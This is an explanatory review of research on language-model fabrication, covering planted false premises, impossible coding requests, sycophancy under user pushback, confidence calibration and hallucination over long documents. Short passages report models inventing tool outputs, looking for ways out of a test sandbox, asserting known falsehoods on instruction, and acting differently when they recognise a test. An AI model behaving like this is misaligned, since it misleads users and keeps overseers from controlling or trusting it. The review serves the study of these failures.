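Restricting the years also made the task harder. All the ranges ended in 2025, and half covered five years or less, so the prompts demanded references on a topic the models knew little about. Allowing fewer than five references would have helped to separate the effect of the demand from the effect of limited knowledge, but every version of the prompt asked for an exact number. The models are also old or small, so the table is a better guide to the direction of these effects than to current rates.

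### False details in medical questions

Researchers can test how a model handles false premises by planting an invented detail in a realistic question and checking whether the model builds on it. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which named something that does not exist. Because the thing is invented, graders can mark any substantive description of it as wrong without searching the literature. Allaf and Ozcan also sorted errors by severity, because a dentist who follows an invented treatment protocol may do more harm than one who looks for an invented article.

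Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, planted "hallucination traps" in multi-turn medical conversations and clinical case reports. Sixty licensed physicians helped validate the benchmark's 4,695 samples. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, hallucinated at a rate of 29.1%, and some open models exceeded 57%.

All the models had trouble with fabricated medical data and nonexistent guidelines. The guideline cases are closely related to fabricated citations. If a user mentions a nonexistent guideline and the model explains what it recommends, the model is making up contents for the user's false reference. A reader who sees only the advice can't tell whether the user or the model invented the source.

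### Code that nobody can write

Programming requests make good tests because some are provably impossible. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 such requests in six programming languages and gave them to 17 open models. Some requests contradict a mathematical theorem, and others name a package (a ready-made code library) that sounds real but that nobody has published. A smaller group includes misspelled names and altered versions of familiar problems.

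The models wrote code with no basis in reality in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. Failure rates for individual models ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibility than at recognising an invented name:

| Type of request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
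|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A larger model has more chance to learn the well-known impossibility theorems because textbooks and papers repeat them, but no text lists the packages that don't exist. A model could infer that a package name is invented only from never having seen it, and it has rarely seen many real packages either. Misspellings are easier to detect because they resemble a very common name. The models accepted 14% of misspelled package names but 94% of nonexistent JavaScript packages.

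Attackers can register a package under a name that models tend to make up. A developer who runs a model's installation command containing that name then installs the attacker's code.

Some responses also included invented sources. When asked for code that relied on a guarantee Intel's processors do not give, gpt-oss 120B invented a quotation from the Intel manual stating the guarantee. When asked for the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", an algorithm that does not exist, the same model credited it to a mixture of real and invented authors. Nobody had asked for references in either case. The model seems to have added them because convincing technical documentation usually has them.

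In 19% of the failures, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. These made up about 10% of all responses to impossible requests. Including refusals, the models identified the problem in about 41% of responses, and in roughly a quarter of those they went ahead regardless. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the failures by type, and its labels matched a human's on only 67% of a sample of 42.

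Warnings made up 4% of failures for the two weakest models and 29% for the three strongest. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models first learn to notice a problem and only later learn to act on it. This is a reasonable guess, but the pattern comes from comparing different models, not one model at different stages of training, and the correlation is weak enough that chance could explain it.

The wording of a request mattered too. Each request had one of ten framings:

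| Framing | Share of responses with baseless code |
|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 64% |
| Modernising an existing service | 63% |
| Request from a tech lead | 56% |
| Tight deadline | 52% |
| Quick question | 44% |
| Someone learning the language | 43% |

Everyday pressure, such as a deadline or a boss, had little effect. Requests that presented the task as settled, routine work produced the most failures. This fits this section's opening account, since a request for internal documentation presupposes that the package exists, while a learner's question leaves more room for correction. The comparison is imperfect because each framing was tested on a different set of 20 to 30 requests. The measured gap between documentation and the two kinds of question was 21 points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 34.

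MiniMax-M3 had the fewest failures, but on 28 of 361 prompts, including 8 that had a solution, it used its entire allowance of about 16,000 tokens on reasoning and never answered. With eight times the allowance, it still left five unanswered. All 17 models have openly available weights, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

### Missing files and missing tools

A user can also introduce a false premise by accident, for instance by asking for a summary of an attachment they forgot to include. Anthropic tests how its models handle such prompts and publishes results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled blanks. The other requests work that needs a tool the model does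 not have, such as a database connection.

Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of the prompts with missing material, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier Claude model. The results for missing tools varied far more, and they did not follow the results on a separate test of false premises:

| Model | Rejected the false premise | Did not pretend to have the missing tool |
|---|---|---|
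| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 84.8% |

Opus 4.6 was a much stronger model than Haiku 4.5 and rejected false premises more often, but it acted as if it had a missing tool about twice as often. Earlier models often wrote out a command and a made-up result, as if a real database had replied. The context shows which tools a model has, so a lack of knowledge can't explain this. Training on tasks with tools may have made models likely to write a command followed by a result, even when no tool was there to produce one.

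Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models in about 4,100 simulated sessions. The results are average severity scores from a judge model, so they can be used to compare models but not to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use.

Anthropic also lists impossible tasks among the audit's possible blind spots. Models have sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox, the closed environment that confines them during testing, when a task couldn't be done inside it. An impossible demand can therefore lead a model with tools to take an unwanted action or invent an answer.

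### Fabrication or obedience

A model that describes a nonexistent package may not have recognised that the name was invented, or it may have had the information to object and followed the request anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. Looking up the name in a registry would help a model that cannot tell real packages from invented ones. A model that already warns about the name mainly needs to stop after the warning.

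Testers can begin to separate these cases by running the same prompts without the planted detail. Suppose a model reads 100 case notes, each mentioning a different nonexistent blood test, and treats the test as real in 60 of them. When the testers delete the sentence about the blood test, the model invents a finding of its own in 5. Those 5 inventions cannot come from accepting the false premise, because the prompt no longer contains it. The effect of the planted sentence is the difference of 55 percentage points.

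That effect still includes both cases where the model didn't recognise that the test was fake and cases where it did but went along anyway. To separate them, the testers could ask in a fresh conversation whether each test exists. If the model says it knows of no such test for 40 of the 60, it had the information to object in those cases. The testers would also have to ask about real but obscure tests, since otherwise a model that denied everything would get a perfect result.

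As a control in the coding benchmark, Dasu and colleagues changed some of the requests slightly so that a solution existed, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one. On these 91 solvable requests, the share of responses with invented content fell from 54% to 5%, and the models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. The impossible element in the request therefore caused most of the failures.

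Models that invented more on impossible requests also tended to invent more on solvable ones, with a correlation of 0.64. Dasu and colleagues take this as evidence of a general tendency to fabricate. That tendency may explain why some models do worse than others, but the drop from 54% to 5% shows that the request itself also has a large effect. The clearest sign of obedience is the 19% of failures in which the model gave a warning first. The true share of failures due to obedience may be higher, because a model can have usable information about a problem without writing a warning.

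Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that fabrication can fall while obedience rises. The model invented the contents of its input less often than its predecessors, but was more likely to assert claims it knew to be false when a developer told it to and the harm seemed low. A benchmark that combined the two into one honesty score could show no change.

Another weakness of tests with planted details is that a model may recognise them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. If a model checks details more carefully when it suspects a test, it will look more reliable in these tests than it is in ordinary use. cheema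 objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large an effect recognising a test has, or even of its direction.

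## What pushback does to answers and confidence

When a user challenges an answer, a model can give up a right answer or defend a wrong one. For example, it can withdraw a citation to a real article because the user doubts it, or insist that an invented article exists. Simply making a model less likely to change its answers would reduce the first error but increase the second.

Most studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that change after pushback. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right, and a user then objects to every answer:

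| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped | 14 | 6 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 6 | 14 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 20% |
| Right at the end | 62 | 78 |

Model A abandons a fifth of its right answers and corrects a fifth of its wrong ones, so it changes answers regardless of whether they are right. Its accuracy falls because it started with more right answers than wrong ones. Model B abandons about 9% of its right answers and corrects 47% of its wrong ones. A model that ignored every objection would have a flip rate of zero, and its accuracy would stay at 70%, which is lower than model B's accuracy after pushback.

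### Replaying a conversation with and without the objection

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 short replays. Each replay contains a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The control is the same transcript without the user's line, and the effect of the line is the difference:

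$$\text{effect} = P(\text{flip} \mid \text{line}) - P(\text{flip} \mid \text{no line})$$

The control matters because models also change answers that nobody has challenged. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in up to 26% of replays, and a plain flip rate would count all of these changes as effects of the user's objection.

Huang and Zhang wrote nine lines. Some state an opinion, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", while others dispute the answer without naming another one, such as "I don't think your answer is right". There were also two insults and one line that agreed with the model. The first set of questions consisted of 240 short accounts of something a person did, which the model had to judge morally wrong or acceptable. The table shows how many percentage points each line added to the flip rate of four models:

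| Model | Opposing opinion | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' sycophancy rankings when users gave opinions were almost unrelated to their rankings when users disputed answers, with an average correlation of −0.01. Within each kind, different wordings gave similar rankings (correlations of 0.82 for opinions and 0.88 for disputes). Whether one model is more sycophantic than another therefore depends on what the user said. The insults and a plain "Are you sure?" had the smallest effects, about 2 to 3 points on average.

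The models changed their answers most on questions they were unsure about. Huang and Zhang first asked each moral question 21 times. The opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where a model's answers had been clearly split than where all 21 had agreed. Consistent answers also changed sometimes, and because they were much more common, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions.

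An opposing opinion barely affected two of the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect at any level of uncertainty, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 2 of 24,000 replays of its usual verdicts. Huang and Zhang did not treat any answer to the moral questions as correct, so these results can't show whether the two models would also keep a wrong answer.

### Recalculating or giving in

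To tell corrections from capitulations, Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems with known answers. Each problem repeats a simple rule many times and asks whether the final number is above or below a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved like model B. It abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points after the opposing opinion and 65 points after the dispute. Haiku 4.5 did worse than model A, abandoning right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones after the opposing opinion.

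The replies show why. Without pushback, Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies. Under four of the six civil objections, that share rose to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work.

One problem asked whether the result after 54 rounds was larger or smaller than 93.5. The correct result was 87. Haiku 4.5 calculated 93, so it correctly answered "smaller" despite getting the number wrong. When the user said they were fairly confident that the answer was "larger", the model wrote that it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave the result as 94.

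Showing the calculation behind an answer can make a model less likely to change it under pushback, even when the answer is wrong. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with complete, correct calculations, pushback raised the flip rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 when the transcript gave just the number and the verdict. When the calculation contained a planted error, the effect of pushback under two of the disputes was 29 and 41 points smaller than when the wrong answer appeared alone. This pattern was less clear on new problems, and for Haiku 4.5 it reversed when the pushback was an opposing opinion.

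Results on moral questions did not carry over to arithmetic. Opinions swayed GPT-5-mini more than any other model on moral questions but barely swayed it on arithmetic. A model's record on either kind of question may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles a disputed reference.

### Confidence after an objection

A changed answer would do less harm if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues test whether it does using ECE@T, the expected calibration error for only the answers at turn $T$ of a conversation. A persuasive message raised Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 6.4 to 26.4 points on trivia and from 7.3 to 21.6 on science questions. Pooling all turns of the trivia conversations gave an error of only 9.4, which would have hidden the jump at the second turn.

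The model became overconfident, and far more of its answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the message, its answer had changed from right to wrong, so users can't treat rising confidence as a sign of an improved answer.

The proposed correction, MTCal, is a small network that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the chance that its answer is right. To train it, Zhang and colleagues group the answers at each turn by the model's own confidence and use each group's accuracy as the target. If answers with about 90% confidence at the second turn are right only 60% of the time, the network learns to output 60% for them. In tests on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, MTCal kept the error below 10 points at each of the first two turns. For Llama on trivia, the error was 5.0 points at the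 first turn and 2.3 at the second.

A companion method, ConfChat, uses these estimates to choose words as the model writes. From the second turn on, it also considers words the model favoured in its first answer. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under persuasion and was 1.3% higher even before any pushback. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply them. ConfChat also slows the model.

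Zhang and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in its later answers using only the original question, without the intervening conversation. For Llama's second answers on trivia, this reduced the error from 26.4 points to 8.1. Much of the excess confidence therefore seems to come from the conversation around the answer, so leaving it out when measuring confidence may be a simpler partial remedy. The improvement was smaller for the other two models, at about 9 and 5 points.

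### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

After pushback, a conversation contains both the user's objection and the model's own first answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated their effects. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had answered and how accurate that model was, and let it choose again. In half of the conditions, they hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx".

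In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points, although this added no new evidence. The effect on answer changes disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. On an easy task, the model usually corrected a wrong answer presented as its own, so it wasn't simply copying.

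*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a similar bias in six open models, which assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence estimate improved calibration.

The opposite bias appeared in the response to advice. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other of two options. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, the model's confidence should become

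$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $a = 0.7$, opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.63, a drop of 17 points. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence by 2.6 times as much as it should have, on average. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

In this example, the average would turn the drop of 17 points into about 43 and leave the model at 37%, so it would switch answers. When the model could see its answer, opposing advice counted about twice as much as it should. Here that would be a drop of 34 points, but seeing the answer would add back 21, so the model would end at about 67%, close to the correct 63%.

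The measured averages show the same partial cancellation. With its answer visible, Gemma was 21 points overconfident when it received no advice and 9 points overconfident after opposing advice. With its answer hidden, it was 30 points underconfident after opposing advice.

In another test, the adviser was right half the time on two-option questions, so its advice provided no information. Gemma still switched more than half the time when it couldn't see its own answer and its confidence was below 77%.

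This account explains how the same model can defend a guess until someone contradicts it and then overreact. GPT-4o showed both biases too. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary conversation, where the user doesn't state an accuracy and may give no alternative. The account also doesn't explain why Sonnet 4.6 responded to an objection by recalculating while Haiku 4.5 usually did not.

### Ten turns of pressure

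*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google respond when a user keeps objecting. The models acted as judges, deciding, for example, whether a text was toxic or whether an AI wrote it. After each verdict, the model faced up to ten turns of pressure. Some conversations repeated one tactic, such as mild doubt or the false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In others, a second model read the conversation and wrote a new argument at each turn.

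Asking again with trivial changes, such as a random string in the prompt, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Repeated doubt, counterarguments and appeals to authority each left about 80% of verdicts in place and had little further effect after the second turn. The invented reviewers had the most effect after one turn, leaving about 73% in place. The adaptive persuader had less effect at first but kept changing verdicts, and only about half still stood by the tenth turn. A judge's stability without pressure poorly predicted how easily it could be persuaded. Claude Opus 4.6 was the steadiest judge when simply asked again but the fourth easiest to persuade.

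On items with a known right verdict, between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure moved away from it, as did 70% under the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that a tendency to give in overpowers accurate reassessment. But these shares depend on how many verdicts were right to begin with. In the opening example, 70% of model A's changes are in the wrong direction only because 70% of its answers started out right. If the judges were right on about 60% of these items at first, random changes would produce shares like those under scripted pressure. Those figures would then mean that the judges failed to reassess the evidence, and accuracy would still fall.

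The absolute rates are also higher than they would be on ordinary material, because the researchers picked borderline items. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. Disagreement among the nine judges before any pressure began was the best warning sign that a verdict would change, which fits Huang and Zhang's finding that models change their answers most easily when their confidence is low.

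### Whether training causes it

Researchers often blame sycophancy on training with human preferences, since people tend to reward agreement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to released ones. They measured how firmly a model holds its answer by comparing its probability with that of the answer the user suggests:

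$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}$$

The gap is the difference in natural log probability between a model's own answer and the suggested one. A suggestion reduces this gap, and the model can switch only if the reduction, called the push, is at least as large as the gap. Suppose the push is 1. A model that gives its own answer 80% and the suggestion 10% has a gap of 2.1 and keeps its answer, while a model with 45% and 35% has a gap of 0.25 and switches. A model can therefore have a low flip rate because it was very sure to begin with, even if the suggestion influenced it as much as it influenced a model that switches often.

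Post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choice of answer about two to twenty times larger, mostly without a matching gain in accuracy. As a result, post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models when a suggestion came before the question.

The pattern reversed when the user objected after the model answered. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their right answers. The released models gave up more than half of the right answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user instead named a wrong alternative, the trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence had changed only 12% to 52% of answers when it came before the question.

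The effect of preference training on capitulation varied by model family. In the Tülu 3 family, capitulation was highest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, capitulation increased at every stage of training.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 saved versions of 30 models and reached a different conclusion. Most of the models already yielded before post-training, and later stages raised or lowered this tendency by a median of 11 points. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction-style text late in pretraining.

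Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves and mostly used moral questions, while Yao and colleagues challenged correct answers that the models had chosen. A model may abandon an answer more easily if it would not have given that answer itself. The distinction between base and trained models is also less clear when pretraining includes instructions. Text that teaches a model to follow users is a plausible common cause, but neither study isolates its effect.

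Later training had a clearer effect on which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for the released Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for answers that change without pressure. Predictions based on the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error, while predictions based on a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed 19%. An audit of one model is therefore a weak guide to which questions another model trained from the same base will yield on.

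Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding agreement also damages calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B for 750 steps, giving it 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, deducting 1 point for contradicting it, and adding a bonus for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for a control trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the model rewarded for agreement.

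The rewarded model's differences from the original ($p = 0.38$) and the control ($p = 0.41$) were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show the collapse named in the paper's title. It doesn't rule out harm either, because the training was short, the model often resisted the planted answers at first, and the test questions contained no pushback. A standard correction applied afterwards reduced the rewarded model's error to 0.042, compared with 0.060 for the original and 0.037 for the control, which gives further reason to doubt lasting damage in this case.

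### When the user disputes a reference

None of these studies told a model that a reference it had given could not be found. That objection differs from "Are you sure?" because a failed search is evidence. Suppose a reference has a 70% chance of being real, and the user would find a real one 90% of the time. After a failed search, the chance that it is real falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.19$$

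If a user searched for a reference and couldn't find it, a model that then withdrew the reference would be updating correctly, even though a flip rate would count the change as giving in. If the user had only expressed doubt without searching, the model's estimate of the probability that the reference exists should hardly change.

The encouraging result from Sonnet 4.6 may not carry over to references. The model corrected its arithmetic by reworking the problem, and the question contained everything it needed. A model without search can't check a half-remembered article this way. It can only draw on the same memory again, and any replacement it offers may also be invented.

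## Fabrication when reading very long documents

A user who pastes the relevant articles into a chat no longer depends on the model's memory, but the model can still report things that the articles don't contain. Suppose the user supplies 300 papers on hospital pharmacy and asks what Orvanger and Tsele concluded about night shifts. If none of the papers mentions them, the model should say so, and any summary of their conclusions is fabricated.

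Fabrication is hard to measure with real documents. A model may have learned an answer in training, so a correct reply doesn't show that it used the document. And before marking a reply as fabricated, a grader has to be sure that the fact appears nowhere in several hundred pages.

### Asking about things that are not there

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoided both problems by generating the facts before the documents. In this method, called RIKER, software fills a database with invented landlords, tenants and employees, then uses templates rather than a language model to turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The records are consistent with each other, so the agent who closed a lease also appears in the report on that deal. Because the facts are invented, no model can recall them from training, and a program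 can mark the answers against the database, which holds every fact.

About half of the questions are about a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Another 40% require combining documents, for instance to count a landlord's leases. The remaining 10% are probes for fabrication. Some probes are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, whose name is drawn from the same pool as the others so that it looks plausible. Others are about a detail that an existing document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The only right answers to these probes are "Unknown" and "N/A".

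RIKER scores these groups of questions separately. Misreading a rent of 1,450 as 1,540 lowers a model's grounding score, which is the share of single-document questions it gets right. Stating a rent for a tenant who doesn't exist raises its fabrication rate, which is the share of probes it answers wrongly. Questions that combine documents count towards neither measure, because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

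The two scores can diverge widely. In a much larger follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored 91% and 90% on grounding, the ability to find facts in the documents, but their fabrication rates were 3% and 50%. A test that covered only facts in the documents would have rated the two models about the same.

### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

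The follow-up processed 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them input. It covered 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000, dropping models that did not support the longer inputs. Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness is used in choosing each token, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. The rates below are the lowest each model achieved at any temperature on any hardware, so they somewhat understate its typical rate.

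| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

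At 32,000 tokens, 7 of the 35 models fabricated on fewer than 10% of the probes, and the median model fabricated on about a quarter. At 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, no model did, and the lowest rate was Qwen3 Next 80B's 10.25%.

That last result is less serious than it sounds, because only two of the seven models that began below 10% were tested at 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.5, which had the lowest rate at both shorter lengths, was not one of them. A fairer comparison uses the 11 models with results at every length. Their average fabrication rate was 24% at 32,000 tokens, 27% at 128,000 and 39% at 200,000, and all 11 had a higher rate at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. Two GLM models account for much of the increase after 128,000 tokens. Without them, the averages rise more slowly and steadily, from 26% to 30% to 35%.

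Some models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Roig names three weak models that did so: Llama 3.1 8B, Granite 4.0 H Small and Llama 3.2 1B, whose rate fell from 47% to 28%. Overall accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and the Granite model fell by about ten points at the same time. These models may have lost track of the documents and answered "Unknown" more often, which would improve their results on the probes and worsen them on everything else. GLM 4.7 is a more interesting exception because it was a fairly strong model. Its rate fell from 16% to 10% before jumping to 47%.

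Model size did not reliably predict the fabrication rate. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 had a rate of 40% with 8 billion parameters, 50% with 70 billion and 27% with 405 billion.

Temperature affected fabrication much less than the choice of model did. Of the four temperatures tested, zero gave the lowest fabrication rate in 42 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, and a higher setting did in the other 48. Roig takes this as evidence against the common advice to set the temperature to zero for factual work. But if temperature made no difference, zero would have had the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations. The better argument against zero is that models got stuck repeating themselves more often at that setting. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did this in 2.6% of its responses at temperature zero and 0.05% at temperature one.

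Hardware made almost no difference to fabrication rates, which usually differed by less than three percentage points between Nvidia and AMD chips. Even two identical Nvidia servers differed by 2.4 points on one model. The exception was DeepSeek V3.1, whose rate at 32,000 tokens was 6.4% on Nvidia and 14.4% on AMD. Roig suspects the two systems ran different versions of the software that serves the model.

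The number of probes matters more than either setting. Roig's original study used only about 11 probes at 32,000 tokens and measured a fabrication rate of 41% for Qwen3 Next 80B. With more probes, the rate was 7%.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini models

Roig tested only models with openly available weights, and there is less comparable evidence on the leading commercial models. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a test from the analyst firm AIMultiple last updated in August 2026, uses 14 real transcripts about company results, published after the models' training data ended. Each of its 204 claims gives a figure that the transcript never discusses, such as DocuSign's carbon emissions for a certain quarter. The model receives the transcript among many others, some of which report such figures for other companies, and has to answer that the figure is not mentioned.

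| Model | Tokens in the input | Right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,000,000 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,000,000 | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 850,000 | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,000,000 | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 250,000 | 33.3% |

Claude Fable 5 got every item right, but it received the text as a file and searched it with tools, so its score is little evidence of how well it reads a long context. The other results show that a strong model can resist fabrication at a million tokens, but not whether length makes fabrication harder to resist, because Dilmegani tested each model at only one length.

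The scoring may also be too harsh. A model that answers "no" to the claim about DocuSign gets no credit, on the assumption that it fabricated a different figure, but the answer may only mean that DocuSign reported no such thing. The published scores don't separate these answers from answers that accept the false figure.

A second test suggests the opposite about Claude. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated a catalogue of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures and cut it into lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read all of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models read only those up to 128,000 tokens. When Eliav asked for facts that the catalogue doesn't give about an entity in it, the models fabricated none of 5,760 answers. The large count overstates the strength of this evidence, because there were only about 120 different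 questions, each put to several models, three times in each of four page formats.

At great lengths, the models failed by declining to answer. Up to 64,000 tokens, they found at least 98% of the facts that were in the catalogue. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87%, depending on the format, and in one format three-quarters of its failures were refusals. Near the models' limits, refusals rose from 0% to as much as 90%. A model that refuses everything can't fabricate, so the absence of fabrication at the longest lengths is weak evidence of careful reading. It is much stronger evidence at shorter lengths, where the same models answered nearly everything correctly.

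The kind of question probably explains part of the contrast with Dilmegani's results. Every entry in Eliav's catalogue covers the same fixed list of attributes, so the text may contain no tempting wrong answer to a question about any other attribute. In Dilmegani's test, the carbon emissions of other companies are a tempting wrong answer.

Models can fabricate even when the input isn't very long. *HalluWorld* (2026) gave models computer session records of about 50,000 characters (very roughly 12,000 tokens). The strongest models read values from the record almost perfectly, but when the right answer was "cannot determine", even GPT-5.5 was right only 76.9% of the time.

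### Competition for attention

One proposed cause is that a long text spreads the model's attention too thinly. When a model writes a token, its attention heads give every earlier piece of text a score $s$ for how well it matches what the head is looking up, then turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. The weight on the piece that holds the evidence, with score $s^*$, is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

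where the sum runs over everything else in the context. Every added piece increases the sum and lowers $a^*$, but by how much depends on its score. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, illustrate this with a score of 9 for the right document, 8 for a document on the same topic that lacks the answer, and 1 for an unrelated one. If each document counts as a single piece, the formula gives these weights:

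| Other documents in the context | Weight on the right document |
|---|---|
| 100 unrelated | 97% |
| 1,000 unrelated | 75% |
| 90 unrelated and 10 near-matches | 21% |
| 100 near-matches | 3% |

Each near-match counts as much as about 1,100 unrelated documents. Attention thins out as a text grows, but ten near-matches do far more damage than a tenfold increase in unrelated text. The first ten near-matches take away 76 percentage points, and the next ninety take away only 19 more.

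Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They kept the input at 128,000 tokens, always included the passage with the answer, and varied how much of the remaining text was on the same topic (near-matches). For Qwen2.5 7B on one set of questions, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first tenth of near-matches. Removing near-matches therefore helps little unless nearly all of them are removed, which favours fetching fewer documents.

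In all of those questions, the answer was in the text. When the answer is missing, the attention weights still have to add up to 1, so much of the weight may go to the most similar text. A model asked for the rent of a tenant who doesn't exist may attend to another tenant's lease, where the rent would make a plausible answer. In a long conversation, the similar text can include the model's own earlier mistakes.

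Two studies of shorter inputs support the idea that near-matches cause fabrication. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) posed legal questions that could not be answered from the supplied text. With random text, the model correctly declined to answer 95% of the time. With passages that a search engine had picked as relevant, it declined only 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the search method.

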